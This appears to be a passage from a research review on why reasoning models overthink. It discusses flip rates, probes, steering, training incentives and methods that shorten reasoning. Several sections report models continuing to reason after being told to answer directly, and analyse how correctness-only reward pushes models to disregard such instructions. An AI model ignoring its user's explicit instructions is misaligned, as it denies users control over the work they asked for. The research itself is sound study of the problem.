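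Caldarella and colleagues conclude that shortening a trace reduces wasted reasoning but doesn't prevent flips. In their tests, stopping once the answer had stayed the same for five lines cut the average length from 17.2 lines to 8.9, but the flip rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. That rise is hard to reconcile with their definition of a flip. Accuracy and the flip rate should add up to the share of questions on which the model could give the right answer at some point, which was 76.6% for the full traces. Cutting the traces can't raise that share, yet accuracy and the flip rate under the five-line rule add up to 82.7%. The two figures may come from different traces or use different denominators. Accuracy also fell under the rule, which is better evidence that the rule didn't help.

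Among the image models, DualMind-VLM, which its developers trained to choose whether to reason at all, wrote half as many lines as VL-Rethinker. It flipped on 8.6% of questions, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker, and their accuracy was almost the same. These are different models, so the shorter traces may not be the reason for the fewer flips.

### Lost answers in compressed models

In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether extra thinking causes lost answers. They quantized the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model in several ways, storing its numbers with fewer bits to compress it. They then ran it on MATH500 and had GPT-5 sort its errors into four categories. One category, overthinking, covers traces that reach the correct solution but don't commit to it, including those that keep opening new lines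 of reasoning and never give a final answer.

| Version of the model | Average tokens | Errors out of 500 | Overthinking errors | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 5,200 | 72 | 19 | 26% |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 6,800 | 142 | 39 | 27% |
| FlatQuant, 4-bit | 8,000 | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 23,400 | 265 | 139 | 52% |

Even the uncompressed model lost 19 correct answers it had already found, about 4% of the problems it had solved at some point. The AWQ version lost 37% of the problems it had solved. GPTQ doubled overthinking errors, but it also doubled all other errors, so overthinking's share of the errors did not grow.

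Lotfi and colleagues found that compression mostly changed the model's choices at points where the uncompressed model was already uncertain, and made words such as "wait" and "but" more likely there. When they lowered the scores of 50 such words during generation, the version compressed with AWQ made up to 58% fewer overthinking errors and became more accurate. Penalising random words had no such effect. At least in this model, then, the extra reasoning caused many of the lost answers. Because compression doesn't train a model to prefer long reasoning, the result also shows that a model can become much worse at stopping without acquiring a stronger preference for thinking.

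### Hindsight and reasonable checking

All these measures depend on an answer key that the model doesn't have. Caldarella and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, nobody could deploy their ideal stopping point. A trace also doesn't show whether the model internally registers that its answer is right. Qwen3-8B's first candidate answer on an AIME 2025 problem has about a one-in-three chance of being wrong, judging by the model's score when stopped there. Checking at that point is sensible, even though an analyst will usually find later that the check changed nothing, because the model would have had to run the same check to catch a wrong answer.

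Rechecking a correct answer is harder to justify on easy problems, even though the model can't be sure at the time that the answer is right. Kang and colleagues found that models produced more candidate answers on easy problems than on hard ones, although easy problems need less rechecking. This may be partly because rechecking an easy answer takes little computation. Even so, about half of Qwen3-8B's tokens on MATH500 came after its first candidate answer, which was right about 94% of the time. These findings are consistent with models checking answers habitually, largely regardless of how likely the answers are to be wrong.

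These traces show how the models reason by default, but not whether they would stop if told to, because no one had told them to. In separate tests, Kang and colleagues cut traces from R1 and Qwen3-8B right after a candidate answer, inserted a closing tag to end the thinking phase, and let the model finish. The final answer differed from the candidate in less than 0.5% of cases. The researchers had selected traces in which the correct answer appeared more than six times, so these were problems the models could solve reliably.

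Tu and colleagues inserted the line "Okay, I have finished thinking" and a closing tag either at the very start of a model's reasoning or after its first step. On GSM8K, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model normally used 1,494 tokens per question. It used 1,137 with the line at the start and 431 with the line after the first step. On AIME 2024, the model still wrote 10,817 tokens with the later placement, about half its usual number, and its accuracy fell from 83.3% to 63.3%.

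## What measurements inside the model show

A trace shows that a model wrote "wait" instead of the closing tag, but it doesn't show why "wait" was more probable. Researchers can look for the reason in the calculations that produce each token in open models such as QwQ-32B and the R1 distillations. They have proposed three explanations. The model may be uncertain whether it is ready to answer, its reasoning may conflict with a guess it formed when processing the question, or it may fail to use internal signs that its answer is right. Hu and colleagues' survey lists the last two as mechanisms of overthinking.

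### Probes, attention and steering

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers (64 in QwQ-32B). Each layer produces a long list of numbers for the token, called its hidden state, and the last layer's numbers determine the probabilities for the next token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a hidden state, such as whether the answer the model has just written is right. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains information about correctness, but the model may not use it.

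Attention is the step in each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. The model gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A high weight on the question means the model is drawing on the question at that point, but the weight doesn't show what the model is using that information for.

Researchers use probes and attention measurements only to observe the model. In activation steering, they add a chosen list of numbers to the model's hidden state as it writes and see whether the output changes. This intervention can provide evidence about causes, although one addition may alter several things at once.

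### Confidence before the closing tag

Zhu and colleagues ran QwQ-32B with their template, which closes the thinking phase after a sentence saying that the thinking is finished. They measured the probability that the model gave to the closing tag right after that sentence. It averaged 78.04% on questions that the model then answered directly and 70.12% on those where it explicitly resumed thinking.

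Part of this gap comes from the mix of questions. The probability was lower on MATH500, which supplied 56% of the questions with explicit renewed thinking but 11% of those with direct answers. Within each benchmark, the gap was just over five percentage points (78.64% against 73.46% on GSM8K, and 73.21% against 67.71% on MATH500).

The closing tag was the most probable token in every group. Since Zhu and colleagues always took the most probable token, QwQ-32B would have closed the thinking phase by itself, even on the questions where it then started thinking again. They interpret the slightly lower probability as hesitation about ending the reasoning, but it doesn't explain why thinking resumes after the tag.

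They also compared the model's attention activations, the output of the attention step, just before the first token of the response. For each layer, they calculated the Davies–Bouldin index,

$$DB = \frac{S_1 + S_2}{D_{1,2}},$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the spreads within the two groups and $D_{1,2}$ is the distance between their centres. A low value means that the groups are well separated. The index fell sharply at about layer 5 on both benchmarks and stayed low through the remaining layers. Some separation in the last layers is unsurprising, because they determine how the response begins. Separation by layer 5 suggests that something about the input already distinguishes the two groups before most of the computation has happened.

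In the last layer, the model also attended less to the user's turn and more to the pre-closed text when it answered directly. The word "user", in the marker that opens the user's turn, received 15.8% of the attention before direct answers and 20.6% before explicit renewed thinking. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model treats the pre-closed text as sufficient when it answers directly and returns to the task when it resumes thinking. However, that word is near the start of the input, and language models tend to attend heavily to the first few tokens whatever they contain. For this reason, *The First Impression Problem* left the first three tokens out of its attention measurements.

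These results are all correlations, and question difficulty could explain them all. A hard question may lower the probability of the closing tag and separately make renewed thinking more likely. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models distinguish hard problems from easy ones in their early layers, which would fit the separation at layer 5. Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because on GSM8K the two groups took almost the same number of tokens with normal thinking and still differed by five points. Settling this would require changing the model's confidence or attention while keeping the question the same.

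### The first guess

*The First Impression Problem* comes closer to such a test. It hypothesizes that a model forms a rough guess as soon as it reads a question and keeps rechecking its work if careful reasoning leads to a different answer. When R1 was asked how many Rs are in "strawberry", it spelled out the word and counted three. It then wrote "But I thought strawberry has two Rs" and recounted several times before answering 3.

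To find out what a model's guess was, the researchers closed the thinking phase after a sentence such as "I will answer directly" and began the answer for it. They collected 64 such guesses per question, using four templates. On one AIME problem with the answer 211, R1's guesses lay between 15 and 25. For questions with numerical answers, the deviation of the guesses $g_i$ from the answer $a$ that the model reached by reasoning is

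$$D = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} |g_i - a|,$$

after the removal of extreme outliers. If half the guesses are 2, half are 3 and the reasoned answer is 3, the deviation is 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, the measure is the share of guesses that differ from the reasoned answer.

The researchers tested R1, QwQ-32B and the 14-billion-parameter distilled model on AIME 2024 and 2025, logic questions called KnowLogic, and a letter-counting task in Chinese and English. In all 15 combinations of model and test, outputs were 15% to 43% longer for the half of the questions with the larger deviation.

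Difficulty could again explain this, since hard questions may lead to both bad guesses and long reasoning. To check, the researchers measured how much the model wrote before it first reached its answer. For the distilled model on letter counting and QwQ-32B on KnowLogic, that length was nearly the same whether the guesses were close or far off. Only the reasoning after that point was longer when the guesses were far off. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, though a question that is easy to answer can still be hard to be sure about.

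The letter-counting prompts also told the model to answer directly with an Arabic numeral. The researchers note that this request affects only the form of the final answer and doesn't make current reasoning models skip or shorten their reasoning. They give no figures for this, and the wording could be taken as a rule about format.

### Removing the question and changing the guess

In their first intervention, the researchers let the distilled model reason until it reached an answer, deleted the question from its input and let it continue. The table shows the results, with the reduction in tokens after the first answer in the fifth column.

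| Test | Tokens up to first answer | All tokens, question kept | All tokens, question removed | Cut in later tokens | Accuracy, kept | Accuracy, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting, English | 259 | 541 | 453 | 31% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| Letter counting, Chinese | 245 | 1,082 | 783 | 36% | 73.4% | 72.9% |
| KnowLogic | 4,922 | 6,321 | 5,858 | 33% | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 5,023 | 10,796 | 7,706 | 54% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
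| AIME 2025 | 4,323 | 13,429 | 10,303 | 34% | 36.7% | 46.7% |

A third to a half of the later reasoning therefore depended on the question still being there, and the model lost almost no accuracy without the question. The gain was one problem on AIME 2024 and three on AIME 2025. The researchers attribute the gains on the harder tests largely to preventing traces from repeating themselves until they reached the token limit.

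This intervention removes the question as well as the guess. Without the question, the model can't check its answer against the conditions it was given, so it would probably write less even if it had never made a guess. The result shows that the text of the question causes much of the rechecking, but not whether the guess is responsible. Even without the question, the model still wrote between half and two-thirds as many later tokens.

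The second intervention changed the guess without changing the question. The researchers took the 500 questions with the smallest deviation and the 500 with the largest from the Chinese letter-counting task. For each question, they wrote 50 versions of a plain statement, such as "There are 3 letters 'r' in the word 'strawberry'", and fine-tuned the distilled model on them. The statements gave a wrong number for questions with good guesses and the right number for questions with bad ones. For the controls, they trained the model on similar statements that didn't match the test questions.

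Compared with the control, wrong statements raised the average output from 356 tokens to 455 and lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 83.4%. Correct statements cut the average output from 601 tokens to 412 and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%. Output lengths vary widely within each group, but with 500 questions in each, both differences in average length are more than four times their standard errors.

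This is stronger evidence than removing the question, because the model kept all the information it needed to check its work and its reasoning still changed in the predicted direction. However, the researchers report only length and accuracy after the training, so they are assuming that the statements changed the model's guesses. The training also taught the model a fact about the word, which it could recall at any point, not only when it first read the question. The effect on accuracy shows that the statements influenced the model's conclusions as well as its tendency to recheck them. The experiment also covers only one distilled model and one task, in which guesses are unusually unreliable because tokens hide the individual letters.

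### Attention to the question

The researchers then looked for how an early guess could affect later reasoning. When the distilled model wrote a word of doubt such as "wait", its attention to the question rose to more than four times the usual level in layers 21 to 30 of 48, with no comparable peak in the other layers. A probe could identify the model's most common guess from the hidden states of the question in 85% of test cases, and from the hidden states just before words of doubt in over 72%. The researchers think that attending to the question again brings the guess back into the model's reasoning.

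These measurements fit that account, but they also fit ordinary checking, because a model verifying a count has to look up the word. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model with R1's recipe on Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. Switching off as few as three attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, stopped the model from checking its own answers. They found similar components in a general R1 model. Checking a Countdown answer properly requires comparing it with the target in the question, so attention to the question doesn't by itself indicate a bias.

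Another test in *The First Impression Problem* suggests that the guess's influence usually fades quickly. The researchers took 100 letter-counting questions for which the distilled model usually guessed 2 but correctly answered 3 after reasoning. They forced the model to answer after each sentence of the trace. On average, the guess no longer influenced the answer after one step, in which the model spelled out the word. Its influence declined gradually only in a subset with a strong bias. So if an early guess prolongs the average trace, it must do so without changing the answer the model would give if forced to stop.

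### Signals that an answer is right

A model could only stop at the right time if it had some indication that its answer was correct. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such an indication in five distilled models and QwQ-32B. They divided each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the answer in each piece and judge whether it was correct. They then trained a probe to predict that judgment from the last layer's hidden state at the end of each piece. The best probe was often just a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state.

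They measured success mainly by ROC-AUC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on KnowLogic. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored above 0.9 on AIME. The probe's accuracy for the Llama model on MATH peaked at 79%, but about 77% of that model's intermediate answers were correct, so calling every answer correct would have been nearly as accurate.

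The probes' scores were also close to true probabilities on questions like those they were trained on. On MATH, the Llama model's probe was off by an average of 3 percentage points. A probe trained on MATH and applied to AIME was off by 28 points, and probes trained on mathematics did little better than chance on KnowLogic. The signal the probes detect therefore does not carry over to every kind of question. It may partly reflect how difficult a question is, since the probe could to some extent predict, before the model had written an answer, whether that answer would be correct.

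To see whether the models used this information, Zhang and colleagues ended the Llama model's reasoning on MATH once the probe's score for an answer passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used 24% fewer tokens and scored 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for full traces. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, while using the probe gave 87.4% for the same number of tokens, so the probe's scores were a good guide to when to stop.

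Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but don't use that information efficiently. This inefficiency can explain only a limited amount of overthinking, because the Llama model would still have written four-fifths of its tokens if it had stopped as soon as the probe's reading rose above 0.9. The probe also had an advantage over the model because it was trained on thousands of answers that Gemini had marked right or wrong. The model's own later layers may not have access to the information the probe extracts.

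Later work has extended the method from whole answers to single steps. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States* (2026), Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues trained a larger probe to rate each step while the model is writing. They use the ratings to choose among alternative next steps rather than to decide when to stop.

### Steering a model away from rechecking

Steering can show whether a pattern in the hidden states causes the extra reasoning. One method, SEAL, sorts the paragraphs of a trace into execution (carrying out a step), reflection (checking one) and transition (switching to another approach). It then averages the hidden states at the start of each kind of paragraph. In *The First Impression Problem*, the researchers reproduced the method on the 14-billion-parameter distilled model and give the steering vector as

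$$S = \bar{H}_E - (\bar{H}_R + \bar{H}_T),$$

where the three terms are the averages for execution, reflection and transition. At each paragraph break, they added $S$ to the hidden state in layer 25. On Chinese letter counting, the average output fell from 1,082 tokens to 693, or by 36%, and accuracy rose from 73.4% to 77.4%.

Pushing the model away from the hidden states that go with reflection shortens its reasoning, so those states do more than accompany reflection. This doesn't explain why the model enters them. The formula also subtracts two averages and adds only one, so $S$ pushes against whatever all three kinds of paragraph have in common. A comparison with a random vector of the same size would show how much of the effect is specific to reflection. Hu and colleagues report that steering works only once the model has finished formulating the problem, and that too strong a push can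 make the model return to its original behaviour.

The researchers tested whether the link between bad guesses and long reasoning would disappear under SEAL and several other methods. The table shows the average token count for questions with close guesses and for questions with distant guesses.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens, close guesses | Tokens, distant guesses | Difference | Difference in % |
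|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 935 | 1,229 | 294 | 31.5% |
| Question removed | 72.9% | 727 | 838 | 111 | 15.2% |
| Fine-tuning on shortened traces | 78.9% | 451 | 572 | 121 | 26.7% |
| Preference training on shortened traces | 76.7% | 555 | 813 | 258 | 46.3% |
| Steering (SEAL) | 77.4% | 581 | 805 | 224 | 38.5% |
| Stopping on a correctness probe | 73.1% | 703 | 913 | 210 | 29.9% |

The researchers emphasise the last column and conclude that the guess's influence persists under every existing method. However, every method reduced the difference measured in tokens, and fine-tuning reduced it by more than half. Whether the influence persisted or weakened therefore depends on which measure matters. A fixed percentage difference would be consistent with the guess multiplying the amount of rechecking, but also with a method shortening all traces in proportion.

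Deleting the question did better on the percentage measure, and so did a preliminary method that stops the reasoning when attention to the question gets unusually high. The stopping method left a difference of 9.4% and cut the average output by more than half, with accuracy at 72.9%. This supports the idea that attention to the question marks the start of unproductive checking, at least on letter counting.

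### Whether "don't think" draws attention to thinking

Telling a model not to reason might make reasoning more prominent for it, so the phrasing of a suppression prompt could be a problem. Similarly, the psychologist Daniel Wegner's ironic process theory holds that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep watching for the thought in order to suppress it.

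Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, apply this theory to a different task. They give a model a question and its answer, and ask for a chain of thought that leads from one to the other, for use as training data. Some prompts tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. To measure how strongly the answer guides the writing, they compare the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in view:

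$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{[:t]})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{[:t]})\big)\Big].$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $A$ the answer, $R$ the chain of thought, $R_{[:t]}$ the chain of thought so far, and $H$ the entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. Prompting the model to hide the answer raised this score from 47.5 to 52.5 on the paper's normalised scale, although the chain of thought shared slightly fewer words with the answer.

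Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. They argue this by analogy with Wegner's theory and did not look for such tracking inside the model. The result is also hard to apply to suppression prompts. Hiding an answer means avoiding particular words in the prompt, whereas skipping the thinking phase means leaving out an activity, which the model can do by writing the closing tag. If the instruction mainly made reasoning more prominent, suppression prompts should lengthen traces, but in Liu and colleagues' tests with QwQ-32B, one such prompt shortened the output on every benchmark. The instruction could still make reasoning slightly more prominent and so weaken its own effect. A simple way to test this would be to compare "don't think" with a positive request for the same thing, such as "write only the number".

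### Which explanations have causal support

Of the three explanations, conflict with a first guess has the best causal evidence, because when researchers changed what the model had learned about a word, the amount of rechecking also changed. The evidence comes from one model and one task, and it doesn't fully separate conflict from doubt. Learning the right number gives the model both a first guess that matches its count and more evidence that the count is correct. Training on contradictory statements could help separate the two, because it would make the model uncertain without giving it a single rival answer.

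The evidence from QwQ-32B for doubt alone is still correlational. The evidence for an unused correctness signal is only partly causal. Stopping generation based on the probe's output shows that acting on the signal would save tokens, but it changes the output without changing the signal. Steering the hidden state towards "correct" and checking for an earlier closing tag would test whether the model responds to the signal at all.

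None of these experiments examined why models reject correct solutions supplied to them. One possible reason, based on the first-guess account, is that the solution conflicts with the model's first guess. On AIME 2024, the most common guess was wrong on every problem for QwQ-32B and the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, and on 29 of 30 for R1, so a correct solution placed in the trace would almost always contradict the guess. If this conflict causes the rejection, models given solutions as in Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues' experiments should accept them more readily on problems where their guess is close to the correct answer.

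## What training experiments show about the cause

Measurements inside a model suggest what triggers extra reasoning, but not how training produced that behavior. Reinforcement learning may reward correct answers without giving any extra reward for answering directly. Alternatively, a model may imitate long reasoning traces in its training data. Researchers can test both explanations by training models under different rules and comparing the results.

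### The incentive to keep thinking

A reward for correct answers alone gives a model nothing for obeying "answer directly" and charges it nothing for tokens. Adding both terms to the reward shows how large they would have to be to matter:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - c\,n - d\,\mathbf{1}[\text{disobeys}].$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $c$ is the price of a token, and $d$ is the penalty for thinking after an instruction not to. Training on correctness alone sets $c$ and $d$ to zero. If thinking raises the chance of a correct answer by $\Delta p$ and adds $\Delta n$ tokens, it increases the expected reward whenever

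$$\Delta p > c\,\Delta n + d.$$

In results from Zhu and colleagues, normal thinking raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 37.76% to 94.09% on the GSM8K questions that it answered directly after pre-closed thinking. This added 0.5633 to the expected reward and took 5,014 extra tokens (5,049 instead of 35). If there is no penalty for disobedience, thinking increases the net reward as long as the penalty per token is below 0.5633/5,014, or about 0.00011. If there is no penalty for tokens, it does so as long as the penalty for disobedience is below about 0.56.

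Suppose the training prompts did contain the instruction, and half of a large group of outputs followed it. With these accuracies, the average reward would be 0.66. Group relative policy optimization, the method DeepSeek used for R1, would assign an average advantage of about −0.6 to the outputs that followed the instruction and about +0.6 to those that didn't, so training would make the model follow it less often.

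These figures probably exaggerate the incentive. They cover only the questions that QwQ-32B answered directly, so the model's own behaviour determined the selection. The line about answer format also pushed the model to give a bare number. Liu and colleagues' suppression prompt allowed some working, and their results for the same model show a much smaller incentive on easy problems. The last two columns of the table show the per-token penalty and the fixed penalty that would each cancel the gain from the longer response.

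| Comparison for QwQ-32B | Accuracy gained | Extra tokens | Price per 1,000 tokens | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, normal thinking against direct answers | 56.3 points | 5,014 | 0.112 | 0.56 |
| MATH500, normal thinking against direct answers | 46.6 points | 5,685 | 0.082 | 0.47 |
| GSM8K, no prompt against suppression prompt | 2.2 points | 1,126 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| MATH500, no prompt against suppression prompt | 6.3 points | 1,347 | 0.047 | 0.06 |
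| AIME 2024, no prompt against suppression prompt | 26.7 points | 2,764 | 0.097 | 0.27 |

The incentive argument therefore better explains why a model would avoid giving a bare number than why it would reason at length about a school math problem. On the GSM8K questions where QwQ-32B explicitly resumed thinking, normal thinking took about 1,700 more tokens without improving accuracy. A reward for correctness alone would neither encourage nor discourage those tokens.

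A flat penalty per token would be a clumsy remedy. At 0.112 per 1,000 tokens, the 13,661 tokens that QwQ-32B averaged on AIME would incur a penalty of about 1.5, which is more than the reward for a correct answer. Penalizing the model for thinking only when the user has asked for a direct answer avoids this problem.

The argument also assumes that training includes requests to answer directly. R1-Zero's template always included an instruction to reason first. Training only on prompts like that doesn't reward a model for ignoring requests to answer directly, but it also gives the model no practice in obeying them.

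### Whether reasoning training weakens obedience

If rewarding only correct answers makes models less likely to obey an instruction to answer directly, it might also make them less likely to obey other instructions. R1-Zero scored lower on IF-Eval than its base model, which fits this prediction. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more widely with MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems, ranging from GSM8K to AIME, that each come with one, two or three constraints. The 15 basic constraints cover length, language and keywords, formatting, and fixed opening or closing text. For example, an answer may have to be under 500 words or contain no commas.

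A response passes only if it meets every constraint. The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, passed on 50.7% of the prompts. The RL-trained QwQ-32B passed on 40.2%, close to the 42.6% for the distilled model of the same size. No constraint type involves skipping the thinking phase, so these scores measure general instruction-following.

Fu and colleagues then trained four Qwen base models in several ways. For imitation, they used about 18,000 traces in which QwQ-32B had solved a problem correctly. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded correct answers, and in one variant they added 0.1 to the reward for using the thinking tags. The table shows the number of prompts, out of 420, on which each model met every constraint, converted from their percentages.

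| Base model | Before training | Imitation | Imitation, then RL | RL alone | RL with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42 | 33 | 33 | 40 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 33 | 32 | 44 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39 | 33 | 30 | 35 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41 | 34 | 36 | 33 | 33 |

Fu and colleagues describe a slight but consistent decline in how well models follow instructions after training. However, only Qwen2.5-7B followed instructions often to begin with, and only its decline is clearly larger than chance would produce. Imitation halved the number of prompts it passed, while reinforcement learning alone cut the number by about a third. Imitation also caused a larger drop than reinforcement learning alone in two of the other three models, though only by a few prompts. Since imitation involves no reward for correct answers, the incentive argument can't be the whole explanation.

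They also varied the length of the reasoning by continuing reinforcement learning on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with different caps on output length. Responses that exceeded the cap received no reward. The model met every constraint on 72 prompts before this training, 80 after training with a 1,000-token cap, and 60 after training with an 8,000-token cap. Its average accuracy on harder mathematics tests was 28.7% with the short cap and 39.8% with the long one. In another test, they added "Wait" each time the model was about to stop thinking. The more often they did this, the fewer constraints the model met on GSM8K problems.

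Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. When they repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning trace, Qwen3-32B's pass rate for following instructions rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, although its accuracy on the problems fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Some failures to follow instructions therefore seem to result from this distance. But distance doesn't explain why a model starts thinking when told to answer directly, because that instruction applies before the model has written anything.

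In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how reasoning affects performance on two tests of instruction-following. IF-Eval has 541 prompts with simple constraints that a program can check. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions that combine constraints, for instance by making one depend on another. For most models, they compared ordinary answers with answers to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

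Reasoning lowered the score of every model on ComplexBench and of all but one on IF-Eval. The largest drop on IF-Eval was for Llama-3-8B, a conventional model, which fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. The exception, Mixtral, rose from 53.0% to 56.4%. In the individual failures Li and colleagues examined, models often focused on content and neglected simple rules such as a word limit, or added explanations that broke a rule.

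However, the drops were much smaller for models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IF-Eval without its thinking mode and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek's conventional V3 scored 85.2% and R1 scored 83.3%. On ComplexBench, the gaps for the same pairs were 0.8 and 0.1 points. DeepSeek and Anthropic trained these models for much more than mathematics, which may have preserved their ability to follow instructions. R1's recovery on IF-Eval after R1-Zero's drop also suggests this.

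Li and colleagues also tried using reasoning selectively. When they trained a classifier to decide which prompts needed it, Llama-3-8B regained about two-thirds of its loss on IF-Eval, reaching 69.7%. When the model decided for itself, its score stayed at 59.0%. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B also gained nothing on IF-Eval from deciding for themselves, possibly because they nearly always chose to reason. But on ComplexBench, the 70B model recovered almost all of its loss this way, rising from 60.2% to 66.7%, compared with 66.8% without reasoning. Conventional models can therefore sometimes identify when reasoning will hurt, but not reliably.

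In March 2026, OpenAI also reported that reasoning models have difficulty following instructions about how to word their reasoning.

### Training that shortens or redirects reasoning

In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, ordinary reinforcement learning made reasoning traces shorter, so rewarding correct answers does not always lengthen reasoning. This training was the baseline for the paper's own method, SAGE-RL, which changes how the model generates some of its training examples.

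SAGE keeps several unfinished traces at once. It extends each by several alternative next steps, then keeps the candidates with the highest average log-probability per token,

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

where $x$ is the question and $k$ is the number of tokens so far. When one of these traces produces the closing tag, SAGE accepts it as complete. In SAGE-RL, two of the eight outputs for each training question come from this search and six from ordinary sampling. The method leaves the reward rule itself unchanged. The table shows average tokens, with accuracy in brackets.

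| Model and test | Before | Ordinary RL | SAGE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, MATH500 | 4,882 (83.2%) | 3,907 (83.6%) | 2,915 (84.8%) |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 11,669 (20.9%) | 8,263 (24.1%) | 7,479 (26.5%) |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, MATH500 | 3,871 (91.6%) | 3,219 (92.0%) | 2,141 (93.0%) |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, AIME 2025 | 12,540 (37.1%) | 10,123 (38.4%) | 6,583 (38.0%) |
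| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 5,640 (94.4%) | 4,470 (93.6%) | 3,015 (95.0%) |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 18,342 (67.3%) | 13,981 (66.6%) | 10,052 (66.6%) |

Ordinary reinforcement learning shortened outputs by 17% to 29% in these tests, and SAGE-RL shortened them by 36% to 48%. SAGE-RL matched or improved accuracy in all but one case, where Qwen3-8B lost 0.7 points. Since the two methods differ only in how they generate two of eight outputs, the extra reduction must come from those outputs. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that appears in its samples, and SAGE supplies short correct traces that ordinary sampling rarely finds. Likewise, if a model never obeys an instruction to answer directly during training, even a large reward for obeying would have no effect.

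A cap on output length may explain why ordinary reinforcement learning also shortened the traces, because a trace that reaches the cap gets no reward. The training method may also contribute, since standard group relative policy optimization averages its update over the tokens of each output. If a correct output has an advantage of +1.73, each token has a weight of about 0.006 in a 300-token output but only 0.00006 in a 30,000-token one. The method therefore favours short correct outputs, even though the reward has no length term. For the same reason, it penalises each token of a long wrong output only slightly, which can make wrong outputs longer.

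Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, compared their own method, DASH, with both the standard version and DR-GRPO, a variant that corrects this bias. DASH addresses right-to-wrong flips, for which ordinary training penalises the whole trace, including the reasoning that found the correct answer. DASH looks for phrases such as "the answer is" and splits the trace at each answer the model states. It then assigns each token after the first stated answer an advantage of

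$$a_t = \begin{cases} +|A|\,\alpha_+\,d_j & \text{if its segment ends in a correct answer,} \\ -|A|\,\alpha_-\,w(t) & \text{if its segment ends in a wrong answer.} \end{cases}$$

Here $|A|$ is the size of the trace's usual advantage, and $\alpha_+$ and $\alpha_-$ are fixed scales. The weight $d_j$ shrinks when the model keeps confirming the same correct answer. The weight $w(t)$ can rise from 1 to 3 within a wrong segment, so the penalty grows as the model continues. A trace that abandons a correct answer also receives partial credit, which shrinks the longer the trace runs afterwards.

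Most of their experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The table gives accuracy on AIME and averaged over four mathematics tests.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 46.1% | 55.7% |
| Standard method | 61.8% | 45.4% | 57.0% |
| Standard method with a bonus for short correct traces | 58.5% | 45.9% | 56.9% |
| Standard method with DASH | 62.1% | 47.2% | 57.5% |
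| DR-GRPO | 62.2% | 50.3% | 58.1% |
| DR-GRPO with DASH | 65.3% | 47.5% | 59.5% |

DASH raised the average score by 0.5 points over the standard method and by 1.3 over DR-GRPO. Its average response length was within 0.03% of DR-GRPO's, so it saved no tokens by comparison. On AIME 2025, DR-GRPO without DASH scored 2.8 points higher, although Lee and colleagues conclude that DASH achieved the best accuracy there. DASH also changed the content of the reasoning. Phrases that announce a change of approach were 41% less common than with DR-GRPO and words of hesitation were 14% less common, while phrases that point out a contradiction were 13% more common. This suggests that training can make a model less likely to abandon an approach without shortening its reasoning.

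### Training that teaches a model to obey

A model can use fewer tokens without following instructions any better. Suppose training cuts a model's usual trace from 5,000 tokens to 2,500, but the model also writes 2,500 when told to answer directly. The instruction still has no effect. To test whether a model follows the instruction, researchers have to compare its traces with and without it. SAGE-RL and DASH don't make the reward depend on such an instruction, and neither does the adaptive training by Zhang and colleagues, which taught distilled models to resume thinking mainly on hard problems.

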